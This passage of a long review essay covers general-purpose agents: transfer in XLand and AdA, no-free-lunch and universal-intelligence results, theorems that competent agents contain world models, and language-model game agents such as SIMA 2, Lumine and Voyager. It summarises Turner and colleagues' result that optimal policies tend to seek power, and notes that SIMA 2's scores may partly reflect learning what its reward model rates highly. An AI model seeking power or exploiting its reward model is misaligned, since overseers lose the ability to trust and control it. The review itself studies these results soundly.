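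After about 30 minutes of further training on each of a selection of hand-made tasks, the agent's average score rose from 39% of the maximum to 77%. An agent without the earlier training reached only 9% after the same practice. The trained agent also learned to lead the follower in "Make Follow Easy", where it had previously scored nothing. Practice on many tasks can therefore make a new one much quicker to learn, even when the agent fails it at first. But further training changes the agent's weights, so this is no longer a case of simply giving the finished program a new goal.

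AdA is better evidence that practice carries over, because it can discover an unfamiliar rule without any change to its weights. But the test rules come from the same generator as the training rules, and they all have the same form: when certain objects meet a condition, they disappear, and new ones may take their place. AdA has had a lot of practice at working out which rule of this kind applies. Neither study tested whether an agent could learn a different kind of rule, such as one that reverses the controls.

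Holding out a whole relation would be a stricter test. Researchers could train an agent on "near", "on" and "hold" and then give it a goal that uses "see". The first XLand agent would almost certainly fail, because it would receive a code it had never seen and no reward to show when it was right. AdA receives its rewards, so it could in principle work out the meaning over several trials.

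## Must a program with many goals contain a model of its world?

The XLand agents did well on tasks made of familiar parts, but there is little evidence that they could handle new ones. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because no program can beat its rivals at every possible task. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved this for search programs.

### No free lunch

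In their set-up, a program looks for a good item in a finite collection by examining one item at a time. A problem f assigns a value to every item, and the program learns these values only by looking. For any two search programs a₁ and a₂, and any number m of items examined:

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here d is the series of values the program finds, and each sum runs over every possible problem f. Therefore, if all problems count equally, all search programs do equally well on average.

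Suppose a robot is looking for a key in three drawers and has time to open two. Each drawer may or may not contain a key, so there are 2³ = 8 possible arrangements. The table shows in how many of them each search order finds a key:

| Search order | All 8 arrangements | The 4 where drawers 1 and 2 match | The 4 where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer 1, then 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Drawer 1, then 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

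If drawers 1 and 2 always match, trying drawer 3 second is better. But this order does worse in the other four arrangements, and the totals are equal. A program that looks in the first drawer before choosing the second can't do better either, because every unopened drawer contains a key in half of the remaining arrangements.

Wolpert and Macready point out that, averaged over all possible problems, even hill climbing is no better than hill descending for finding a maximum. In most of these problems the values follow no pattern, so a high value gives no information about neighbouring values. The result sounds absurd because we imagine a landscape with hills.

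This doesn't rule out general programs, because nobody needs a program that works equally well in all possible worlds. Performance depends on how well a program is "aligned" with the problems it is given. In most simulated worlds, objects stay where they are and the same action usually has the same effect. A path-finder can exploit these regularities in thousands of different worlds, and doing so makes it perform worse only in worlds that nobody builds.

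The theorem also leaves out programs that have information about a problem beyond the values they have looked up. For example, Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, which uses the structure of partial solutions to rule out whole groups of candidates. A planner that reads a description of its actions has extra information too. But Wolpert and Macready are right to warn against generalising from a few test problems without some reason to think that other problems are similar.

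### Giving simple worlds more weight

If all worlds can't count equally, a measure of general ability has to weight them somehow. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed to weight them by simplicity:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of the policy π in μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 100-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 110-bit program. An environment without any pattern requires a very long program, so it has almost no weight.

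No procedure can compute K exactly for every environment, so turning the formula into a practical test is not straightforward, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable policy, some choice of language brings its score as close as you like to the maximum.

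Legg and Hutter justify their weighting of environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on a wide range of environments but rejects this justification. The razor is meant for choosing between explanations, and it is not obvious why it should determine which environments matter. Someone who wants a kitchen robot has good reason to give kitchens a lot of weight, even if they take a long time to describe.

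### A theorem about competent agents

Even if a program only has to deal with orderly worlds, it might not need to represent how they work. The XLand agents, unlike a planner, never received a description of what their actions do. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not require internal models, because an agent can always observe the world directly.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent can't be good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals without a model of its world, at least in the sense that its choices reveal how the world works. People often cite the older "good regulator theorem" of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) for this conclusion. But as Richens and colleagues explain, that theorem only establishes that the best controller always responds to the same state in the same way. A controller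 that does the same thing in every state would meet this condition.

Their own theorem makes these assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its rules never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the complete state and never chooses at random.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, which the agent must achieve now, on the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one.
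- For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

The two-room world doesn't meet the second condition, because the robot can't relock the door after opening it. So suppose someone has removed the door.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can compute an estimate P̂ whose error is limited:

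|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07. The same limit applies to an agent with δ = 0.9 that can handle goals of depth 901, even though such an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent.

The limit is much less strict for rare events. If P = 0.001, the first agent's error can be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability. Its model may therefore give the event a probability of zero.

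### Finding a probability from bets

In the proof, the agent must choose between two goals. Suppose the lamp has a faulty switch, so that "use" lights it with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The robot will try the switch ten times, putting the lamp out after each success. Its goal is either to step left first and then light the lamp at most k times, or to step right first and then light it more than k times.

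The robot can't influence how often the switch works. Its only real decision is which outcome to bet on, and its first step reveals the bet. If p = 0.7, the chances are:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most |

A perfect agent changes its bet at k = 7, so an observer can estimate p as 7/10 without touching the switch or looking inside the program. Any p between about 0.65 and 0.74 would lead to the same bets, so a finer estimate takes more tries. An agent with δ = 0.5 may accept a bet that is only half as good as the alternative, so it could change at 6, 7 or 8. An observer who repeats this for every state, action and next state gets a complete model of the world.

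A goal with ten tries has a depth of 21, one for the first step and two for each try's subgoals (using the switch and getting the required result). Depth matters because Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at all goals for the next step without a model. To light the lamp on the next step, the robot only has to know that "use" is its best chance, which is true whether the switch works seven times in ten or once in a hundred. A program could therefore have thousands of one-step goals and manage them all with a list of the best actions.

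### Recovering models in practice

Richens and colleagues tested this in randomly generated worlds with 20 states and five actions. Their agents explored at random for 500 to 10,000 steps, built a model from what they had seen, and used that model to plan. A separate program then tried to reconstruct the world's rules from the agents' choices alone.

It used simpler bets than the ones above, on runs of successes or failures. If p = 0.7, for example, three successes in a row (34%) are more likely than a single failure (30%), but four in a row (24%) are less likely. An agent that bets accordingly has already revealed that p is between 0.68 and 0.72. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities:

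| Steps of exploration | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 100 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals help at first, but they can't reveal information the agent lacks. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them, yet the method still worked well on average. However, these agents planned with an explicit model from the start. The experiment is therefore a good test of the method for recovering models, but it can't show whether a network trained without a model develops one.

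### Agents that guess, see little or have gaps

Many real agents choose partly at random and see only part of their world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that choose partly at random, δ must be below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always has at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices reveal nothing about its world.

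When the theorem is extended to partly visible worlds, it applies even to an agent that sees nothing. With no time limit, a blindfolded robot wandering at random will eventually complete its ten tries at the switch. It only needs to know p for its opening bet, and it may reach the goal without noticing. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if slow agents were penalised. It also fails for a blindfolded agent if goals refer only to what the agent observes. I think this is a serious limitation, because the goals in the proof test whether an agent knows the odds but hardly test whether it can find its way around.

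In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav study agents that see only part of their world, and assume that the world regularly returns to its starting point. Under this assumption, an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations.

Another problem is that real agents are good at some goals and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, studied agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. They proved that every imperfect agent of this kind will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, by checking whether its bets fit the true probability. For transitions that pass, they guarantee a smaller error than the original theorem does.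 In one example with n = 100, the guaranteed limit is 0.67% instead of 5.31%.

In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door where the agent's knowledge had passed the test, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. The test requires the true probabilities, so it suits simulators better than unfamiliar worlds. Lu and colleagues also proved that observing behaviour can't replace the test, because a false model can make an incompetent agent look competent.

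### What counts as containing a model?

Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows that it has one. In this sense, an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and history would contain a model, although no part of the table makes predictions. Zhu notes that researchers use the term "world model" loosely, and that even a policy can count as having an implicit one.

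The form of the model matters a great deal to someone building a program. When a language model turns a game's rules into code, a search procedure can use that code to plan for any new goal. Forward-backward representations also serve many goals, but they don't provide a step-by-step simulation. If the model exists only implicitly in a policy's choices, someone has to extract it before a planner can use it.

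In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider the goals in the theorem unnatural and study an agent with a single ordinary reward instead. They calculate how much an observer who knows nothing about a world's rules can learn from the best policy for that reward. In a world with N states and m actions, the observer learns exactly N log₂ m bits, because the policy picks one of m actions in each state. This holds for any reward that isn't the same everywhere.

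For a world the size of the two-room world, with 1,520 states and seven actions, specifying one action for each state takes about 4,267 bits. If any action could lead to any state, a full description of the world's rules would take about 16 million probabilities. An agent with one goal therefore needs to reflect only a tiny part of how its world works.

An agent needs to know more to adapt to changes in its environment than to pursue new goals in the same environment. Richens and colleagues derive this by comparing their theorem with an earlier one, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024), about agents that adapt to such changes. Suppose an indicator on the wall always lights up with the lamp. For any goal in this world, the robot only has to know that "use" turns both on. If someone might cut the wire between them, it also has to know whether the lamp powers the indicator or the indicator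 powers the lamp.

### States that help with most goals

A program can also use a model to find steps that are useful for many goals. If the door of the two-room world is restored, and the robot and the key start on the left, the robot can achieve 2,739 of the 3,779 goals that a user can write as a list of facts. The rest are impossible, such as the goal of standing in the right-hand room while the door is still locked.

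The robot has to open the door for 2,300 of the 2,739 achievable goals, or 84%. Before it receives a goal, fetching the key is sensible because the robot can always put it back. Opening the door is riskier because it rules out the 220 achievable goals that include "door locked".

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general result about such states in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). For example, a robot might stand at a junction where the left passage leads only to room A and the right passage leads to rooms B and C. The robot can never turn back or leave a room. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step can be assigned to the rooms in six ways. Room A is best in two of these and B or C is best in the other four, so going right is optimal for most assignments.

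Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state as, roughly, the average reward that a perfect agent could obtain from that state across many possible reward functions. If each room's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the left passage gives an average reward of 1/2, and the right passage gives 2/3 because the robot can pick the better of two rooms. In general, if the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another (as entering B is a copy of entering A), the first action leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions of rewards.

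This result depends on several conditions:

- The larger set must really contain a copy of the smaller one. If the robot had to alternate between B and C for ever, the right passage would lead to more rooms but offer no more choice, and its advantage would disappear.
- Delays can matter. If the right passage were one step longer and each step of delay halved the value of a reward, going right would be best in only two of the six cases.
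- "Most" refers to the possible ways of assigning rewards, which may differ from the goals people actually choose. If nearly every user wants the robot in room A, it should go left.
- The theorem concerns optimal policies, so a trained agent may behave differently.

### Which general functions are worth having?

These results suggest that a general facilitating function is worth having if it exploits something many worlds share or predicts something many plans depend on. In the two-room world, knowing how the door works is more important than knowing exactly what happens in a far corner. A model can therefore be very useful even if it is accurate only at bottlenecks like the door.

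An explicit model is particularly useful when goals change often, because a program can search it again for each new goal. The program can also compare its predictions with what happens and correct them. A language model can keep such a model as symbolic notes, as GPT-6 Astra does. For goals that take only one step, a list of good actions takes less computation and can work just as well.

A model also lets the program check whether it could undo a step, by searching for a way back before it acts. This is most useful when the program doesn't yet know its goal, because it can explore freely using steps it can undo and put off the others until it knows more.

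## Do language-model agents follow instructions in unfamiliar game worlds?

A program can learn how a world works by acting in it or by reading its rules. People who start a new video game usually already know, for example, that wood comes from trees, that a key probably fits a nearby door, and that a shrinking red bar means they are losing health. Language models have learned much of the same knowledge from text and pictures on the web, so several research groups have built game-playing agents from them. Users can give most of these agents goals in ordinary sentences.

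### Screen, keyboard and mouse

A network built around one game's format, like AlphaZero's chess network, can't be connected to a different game. *Lumine* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, notes that each research environment has its own conventions, while commercial games typically have no programming interface. But nearly all PC games display images on a screen and take keyboard and mouse input. An agent that uses the screen, keyboard and mouse can try any such game without new code to connect it.

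Games need finer control than office software. An agent that fills in web forms can put the cursor on a button and click. In a 3D game, moving the mouse often turns the camera, so the agent has to specify a direction and a distance, and holding a key down may do something different from tapping it. Most games also keep running while the agent computes its next action. ByteDance's agent, Lumine, acted with a delay of a fifth of a second. A version that saw only the latest image kept moving the cursor past its target, because the image didn't yet show the agent's previous movement.

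### How SIMA 2 works

DeepMind's first SIMA (2024) used this interface in a range of 3D games and learned over 600 short skills, such as "turn left", "climb the ladder" and "open the map". It learned language only from descriptions attached to recordings of people playing, so it couldn't follow instructions that used words that weren't in those descriptions.

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast Google language model. DeepMind's researchers chose it over the more capable Gemini Pro because an agent in a running game has to respond quickly. They trained it in ten environments, seven of them commercial games, using several kinds of data:

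- Most of the data came from people playing. In some sessions, one person gave live instructions and another carried them out, so each instruction came before the actions it described. In others, players described their actions afterwards.
- Recordings don't show what players were thinking, so Gemini Pro added reasoning and dialogue to a smaller set of examples.
- Ordinary Gemini training data, unrelated to games, helped the model to keep its other abilities.
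- Finally, the agent practised tasks that each had a starting position, an instruction and a way of checking success, and received a reward when it succeeded.

The game training weakened the model's other abilities but did not eliminate them. Compared with the same Gemini model without this training, SIMA 2 scored 8% lower on a coding test, 15% lower on a mathematics test and 20% lower on a science test. The paper *SIMA 2* calls these losses modest.

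When it plays, the agent receives an instruction, a stream of images, and its own earlier reasoning and replies, but not the game's internal state. It outputs text in a fixed format, which a simple program turns into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. The agent can also write reasoning for its own use or answer the user.

The agent can therefore be given almost any goal expressed in a form Gemini can understand. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house and went there. It followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its game recordings were in English, and it chopped down a tree when given only an axe emoji and a tree emoji. Users can also draw on a picture of the game to indicate a path or an object. These are selected examples, so they show what the agent can do but not how reliably.

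### Results in familiar and unfamiliar games

The researchers first tested SIMA 2 in the ten training environments, from new starting positions. It succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and nearly as often as people with experience of the games. The people had to work within the agent's time limits, some as short as three seconds, and did better without them. SIMA 2 was still weak at combat. To hunt a deer in the Viking game Valheim, for example, a player has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike before the deer runs away.

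A harder test used two environments that were absent from the game training. One was ASKA, another Viking game, in which players build a village and give its inhabitants work. The other was MineDojo, a set of Minecraft tasks with written instructions. The researchers chose 50 kinds of fighting, gathering and crafting task from MineDojo and tested the agent on each kind from 15 starting configurations.

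SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than the first SIMA's in both Minecraft and ASKA. The first SIMA could do only two of the 50 kinds of Minecraft task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, whereas SIMA 2 had some success in 26. In ASKA, the first SIMA could do little more than open the map or pick up something right beside it. SIMA 2 could find a campfire and use menus it had never seen by reading the button labels.

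For comparison, the researchers recruited people who played video games but had never tried Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they succeeded at roughly 19% of a sample of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of 25 ASKA tasks. The researchers conclude that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a human beginner, but warn against reading too much into this. People tended to run out of time, while the agent tended to explore badly. People also worked out the mechanics within two or three tasks, so the researchers counted only first attempts, which leaves out the later attempts where people begin to pull ahead.

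SIMA 2 also played The Gunk, a game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction tool, and got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the story. It saw the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen and worked out that it had to keep the left mouse button pressed. A person gave it instructions along the way, so this tested whether it could carry out unfamiliar steps, not whether it could choose them.

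SIMA 2 needed both general knowledge and game training. Without the game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite the researchers' considerable work on the prompts. Those environments include popular games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim, so a model can be trained on a great deal of text about a game and still be unable to play it with a keyboard and mouse. The first SIMA, by contrast, had practised using the controls but had very little knowledge of anything outside its games. Comparing the two SIMAs doesn't isolate the effect of general knowledge, because SIMA 2 also trained on an extra game and practised with rewards.

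SIMA 2 has trouble with long tasks, partly because it must keep its history short to respond quickly. To work around this, the researchers had Gemini Pro watch the game, keep a written summary and send SIMA 2 one instruction at a time. The two models built a campfire by following a diagram.

### Practising without human players

XLand's generator could calculate every reward exactly, because each goal was a formula about the state of the world. A commercial game has no such formula for "gather the berries". SIMA 2's researchers used other Gemini models to invent tasks and judge the results:

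1. A task setter looks at the game and proposes something the agent can probably do from there.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. A reward model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success.
4. The researchers train SIMA 2 on the scored attempts, and the cycle starts again.

The researchers first tested the method in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, without the task setter. SIMA 2 at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for several hours. But the researchers measured its progress on the same tasks it practised on, and the same Gemini reward model scored both the practice and the tests. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning what this reward model scores highly, although the researchers had adjusted the model's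 scoring to agree with human preferences.

The full method gives better evidence. After practising on tasks generated by the task setter, SIMA 2 learned to use ASKA's unusual crafting menu. With step-by-step instructions from a person, it then built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original version. Like the results from further training XLand's agents, this result is not zero-shot.

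The researchers also used worlds generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind world model that turns a text description into a scene and then generates each new image in response to the user's movements. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) say in *Genie 3* that it runs at 24 images per second and stays consistent for a few minutes. SIMA 2 practised in generated city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores improved on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also improved on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes and included walking to a red mushroom.

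The landscapes were new to both the developers and the agent, at least in their details. But the tasks mostly involved finding something and walking to it. A generated world also has no hidden state that a checker could read, so the scores again depend on a model's judgement of the video.

DeepMind announced Genie 4 on October 27, 2026. The model generates sound and speech, and users can now type changes while the world is running, such as altering the weather or adding a person, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. Users could therefore change the world halfway through an agent's task. DeepMind says such worlds could be used to train agents like SIMA, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*.

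Reports differ on how long a Genie 4 world lasts. The Indian Express says that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) reports that Google's model page gives about one minute of continuous control, and that Google has extended Genie 3 sessions to three minutes for longer exploration. Objects can also change position or appearance during long sessions. An agent might correctly remember where it left a key and find that the key is no longer there, so these worlds are not yet suitable for testing long plans.

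### Long missions in games outside the training data

Lumine plays for much longer. ByteDance's researchers started from Qwen2-VL, a seven-billion-parameter model that handles text and images, and trained it on only one game, the open-world fantasy Genshin Impact. They used 1,731 hours of human play, 200 hours of play with instructions and 15 hours with written reasoning. The agent looks at the screen five times per second and writes out reasoning only when it needs to. Its instruction was to complete the main story.

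| Mission | Game in training data? | Lumine | People new to the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genshin Impact, first act | Yes | 56 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Wuthering Waves, first two missions | No | 107 minutes | 101 minutes |
| Honkai: Star Rail, first chapter | No | 7 hours | 4.7 hours |

The agent and its prompt stayed the same for the two new games. The human times are rough because the estimates for the new games come from only five people, and some players skip the dialogue while others stop to open every chest.

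Written reasoning helped Lumine complete more of the first act of Genshin Impact. The researchers divided the act into five parts and ran each part three times, and Lumine completed 14 of the 15 runs. A version without written reasoning completed 10, because it often left its task for an enemy or a puzzle and then wandered about.

In the new games, Lumine repeated habits from Genshin Impact. It called monsters in Wuthering Waves by the names of Genshin Impact monsters, which was harmless. In Honkai: Star Rail, it kept trying to jump across gaps, although that game has no jumping. Its memory holds only the last four seconds of images and its own written reasoning, so it often started a detour, lost the reason for it from memory, and returned to the same gap.

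These games also give the player a lot of help. A marker on the screen usually shows where to go next, and prompts show which key to press. "Complete the main story" is a run-time goal that takes hours to achieve, but the game supplies most of the subgoals. The results are therefore strong evidence that an agent can transfer its control skills to a similar game, but weaker evidence that it can plan for itself. When Lumine accidentally switched off the marker in an unfamiliar region of Genshin Impact, it wandered for about two hours before switching it back on.

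NitroGen, a model that researchers from NVIDIA and several universities released in December 2025, learned to play from about 40,000 hours of public videos of more than 1,000 games. The videos include a picture of the player's controller that shows which buttons the player pressed. After further training on a game that the researchers had left out of the original training, NitroGen succeeded up to 52% more often than a model trained on that game alone. This is evidence that training on many games helps a model learn another one. It isn't evidence that a user could give NitroGen a new goal, because the model doesn't accept instructions in language.

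### Agents built for ordinary software

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates ordinary programs through screenshots, mouse clicks and key presses. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, argue that such an agent can also act in a physical or simulated space if someone displays that space as a program with buttons. They entered one agent design, running on Gemini Flash models, in four research competitions and changed only the program it had to operate. They also compared the screen with direct text commands on a sample of tasks from each competition:

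| Task | Place in competition | Score using the screen | Score using text commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to a place described in words | 6th | 85.2 | 83.9 |
| Find a place by questioning a guide | 3rd | 63.4 | 67.4 |
| Mark the part of a 3D scan to touch, such as a drawer handle | 1st | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| Mark the objects in a video that fit a description | 2nd | 94.6 | 95.8 |

The small differences between the last two columns suggest that having to work through a screen no longer lowers a good agent's performance much. But the researchers had to build a new program for each competition, and some of these programs carried out much of the task themselves. In the video task, the agent clicked on an object and a specialised model then traced its outline through the video. So the agent was general, but it relied on software that contained much of the task-specific code.

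The programs also waited for the agent to act, which most video games don't do. An enthusiast had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play Portal, a 2007 puzzle game, by pausing the game whenever the model was thinking. The model received screenshots and the player's position, and finished the whole game in about 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*). Portal requires spatial reasoning, but players have been publishing complete solutions for almost two decades, so it is hard to say how much of the reasoning was the model's own.

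### When is a game new to a language model?

A general agent ought to have some kinds of knowledge from the web. Knowledge of what a campfire is lets an agent look for one in any game, so it is a general facilitating function, like a path-finder. A memorised walkthrough is more like task-specific code, except that no programmer had to enter it. A good result may come from either, which is a problem for experimenters.

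Tests in Minecraft can't separate an agent's ability to handle a new game from its prior knowledge of that game, because Gemini's training data already included so much about Minecraft. Much less had been written about ASKA, which has been available only since June 2024. Lumine's base model almost certainly had no information about Wuthering Waves, which came out after its training data ended. Yet Lumine was only 6% slower than newcomers in that game, compared with 49% slower in Honkai: Star Rail, which had come out a year earlier. For Lumine, a new game's similarity to Genshin Impact seems to have mattered more than whether the base model's training data might have covered the game.

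Slay the Spire 2 allows a closer comparison because only parts of it are new. In this card game, the player fights a series of enemies and adds cards to a deck along the way. The sequel was released on March 5, 2026, and PC Gamer's *Slay the Spire 2 dev celebrates its instant success* described it as "more of what you loved". Some of its characters are new, and others come from the first game, which players had been discussing online for years.

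*Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026) describes an evening's experiment with two Claude 4.6 models soon after the game's release. The models received the state of the game as text. In four games with the Necrobinder, a new character, they never beat the first boss. The Necrobinder has a skeletal companion that absorbs damage and makes one of the starting cards stronger. The models never built their strategy around it, although every turn they received a plain English description of how it worked. With the Ironclad, a character from the original *Slay the Spire*, the stronger model got through the first act and most of the second.

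The model then met a new boss that starts a countdown from four and gives the player cards that delay it. To see what would happen at zero, the model didn't play the cards, and it died four turns later. The models could keep notes between games, but they recorded only what had happened and never wrote down a question with a plan for answering it.

The experiment suggests that the models depended heavily on what they had read, but it covers only a few games. The Ironclad is also easier to understand than the Necrobinder, which could explain part of the difference.

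Models have since become much better at these games. In July 2026, The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reported that five set-ups with leading models had not won a single game at the lowest difficulty, where people win 16% of the time. Another agent won 3 games out of 10 with all its memory components off, and 6 when it could consult a stored library of tactical rules. Ou and Chen's *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (2026), which covers the original game and the sequel, reported that by October leading models were winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

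This improvement is too large to dismiss, and better reasoning probably explains much of it. But the sequel had been out for seven months by then, so the newest models' training data could have included players' guides to it. A game released after one model's training ended may be familiar to the next model.

The research group Epoch AI tries to avoid this problem by testing models on obscure games, such as the card game Earthborne Rangers. Another option would be to change the rules of a famous game, for example by swapping the recipes in Minecraft so that a pickaxe needed the ingredients of a boat. What an agent had read about the game would then mislead it. An agent that can learn from what happens would give up the memorised recipe after it failed and look for another, rather than keep trying it.

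## Can a program write the functions it needs while it plays?

SIMA 2 and Lumine choose key presses and mouse movements from moment to moment. A language model can also act by writing code. It writes a short program, and a library runs it in the game and returns the result or an error message as text. The model reads this and writes the next program.

Mineflayer, the Minecraft library that the Gemini 4 agents used, carries out a program's commands and can provide the player's position, inventory, and nearby blocks and creatures. A few lines of code can send the player to a given spot to mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks, which would otherwise take many key presses. The model can also save programs that work and reuse them, building up a collection of functions that no programmer wrote.

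### Voyager's library of skills

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, describe an influential early agent of this kind. Voyager used the language model GPT-4, and its overall aim was to discover as many different things in Minecraft as possible. It worked in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task, based on the player's situation and on which earlier tasks succeeded or failed. Wang and colleagues call this the automatic curriculum.
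2. The system looks up the five stored programs whose descriptions best fit the task and adds them to the prompt.
3. GPT-4 writes a program, and Mineflayer runs it.
4. A second copy of GPT-4, the critic, judges from the player's inventory and condition whether the task is done.
5. If it is, the system stores the program in a skill library. If not, GPT-4 rewrites the program using the critic's advice and any error messages. After four failed versions, it moves on to another task.

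In one case, GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an "acacia axe". After receiving an error message that no such item exists, it rewrote the program to make a wooden axe out of acacia planks.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting. That was 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison, which the researchers had adapted from text tasks. Voyager made iron tools in all three runs and a diamond tool in one.

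The researchers then removed or replaced one part at a time. When they picked tasks at random, the number of different items found fell by 93%, because many tasks are impossible until the player has the right tools. Without the critic, it fell by 73%. A fixed, human-written list of tasks also did worse than GPT-4's own choices, but that list had only ten steps and led to a diamond, so it was poorly suited to finding many different items.

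Without the skill library, Voyager made slower progress later on. To test whether the library was useful elsewhere, the researchers emptied the player's inventory, moved it to a new world and set four new tasks. They also gave the library to AutoGPT, a program that uses a language model to split a goal into subgoals. The table shows the average number of prompting rounds in successful attempts, with the number of successes out of three in brackets. The limit was 50 rounds.

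| Task | Voyager | Voyager without library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3) | 36 (2) | 39 (1) | – (0) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3) | 30 (3) | 30 (1) | – (0) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3) | 27 (3) | – (0) | – (0) |
| Compass | 18 (3) | 26 (3) | 30 (2) | – (0) |

The library reduced the number of rounds Voyager needed by between a fifth and a half. But Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without it, while AutoGPT succeeded in only 4 of 12 with it, so the rest of Voyager's design must have mattered more. The tasks were also not very new. For example, Voyager had made a clock in an earlier run, and a compass has the same recipe with iron instead of gold.

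Voyager wrote only some of the functions it needed. Wang and colleagues supplied functions for exploring, mining, crafting, smelting, killing creatures and using chests, and prompted GPT-4 to use these instead of Mineflayer's more basic commands. They also let the player keep its belongings when it died. The critic's prompt included worked examples, one of which treats rotten flesh in the inventory as evidence that the player has killed a zombie, but the critic sometimes failed to recognise string as evidence of a killed spider.

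The curriculum prompt ruled out building, because Voyager received no images and could not check what a building looked like. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which adds images to Voyager, notes that the prompt focuses on collecting resources. Voyager did build a house and a portal when people acted as the critic or broke the work into steps.

Some of the stored skills are much more general than others. One makes planks from any of seven kinds of log, and fetches a log first if the player has none. This is a general facilitating function, at least within Minecraft. Another mines exactly ten blocks of a particular stone below a particular depth, which makes it task-specific code even though a language model wrote it.

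### Four agents and a dragon

Voyager never got near the end of the game, which is killing the Ender Dragon. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Jeff Clune named this as an even bigger target for AI than collecting diamonds, which Dreamer had done. To reach the dragon, a player has to make iron tools, enter a dimension called the Nether, and collect blaze powder and ender pearls there to craft Eyes of Ender. The eyes lead the player to an underground stronghold and open its portal to the End, where the dragon lives.

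Faldor and colleagues' four Gemini 4 Argon agents killed the dragon without human input, 27 hours and 14 minutes after their first program. By then they had written 2,783 programs. Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) gives the total as 63,313 lines of code, or about 23 lines per program. Faldor and colleagues report a median running time of 33.5 seconds per program, which Infobae calls the average.

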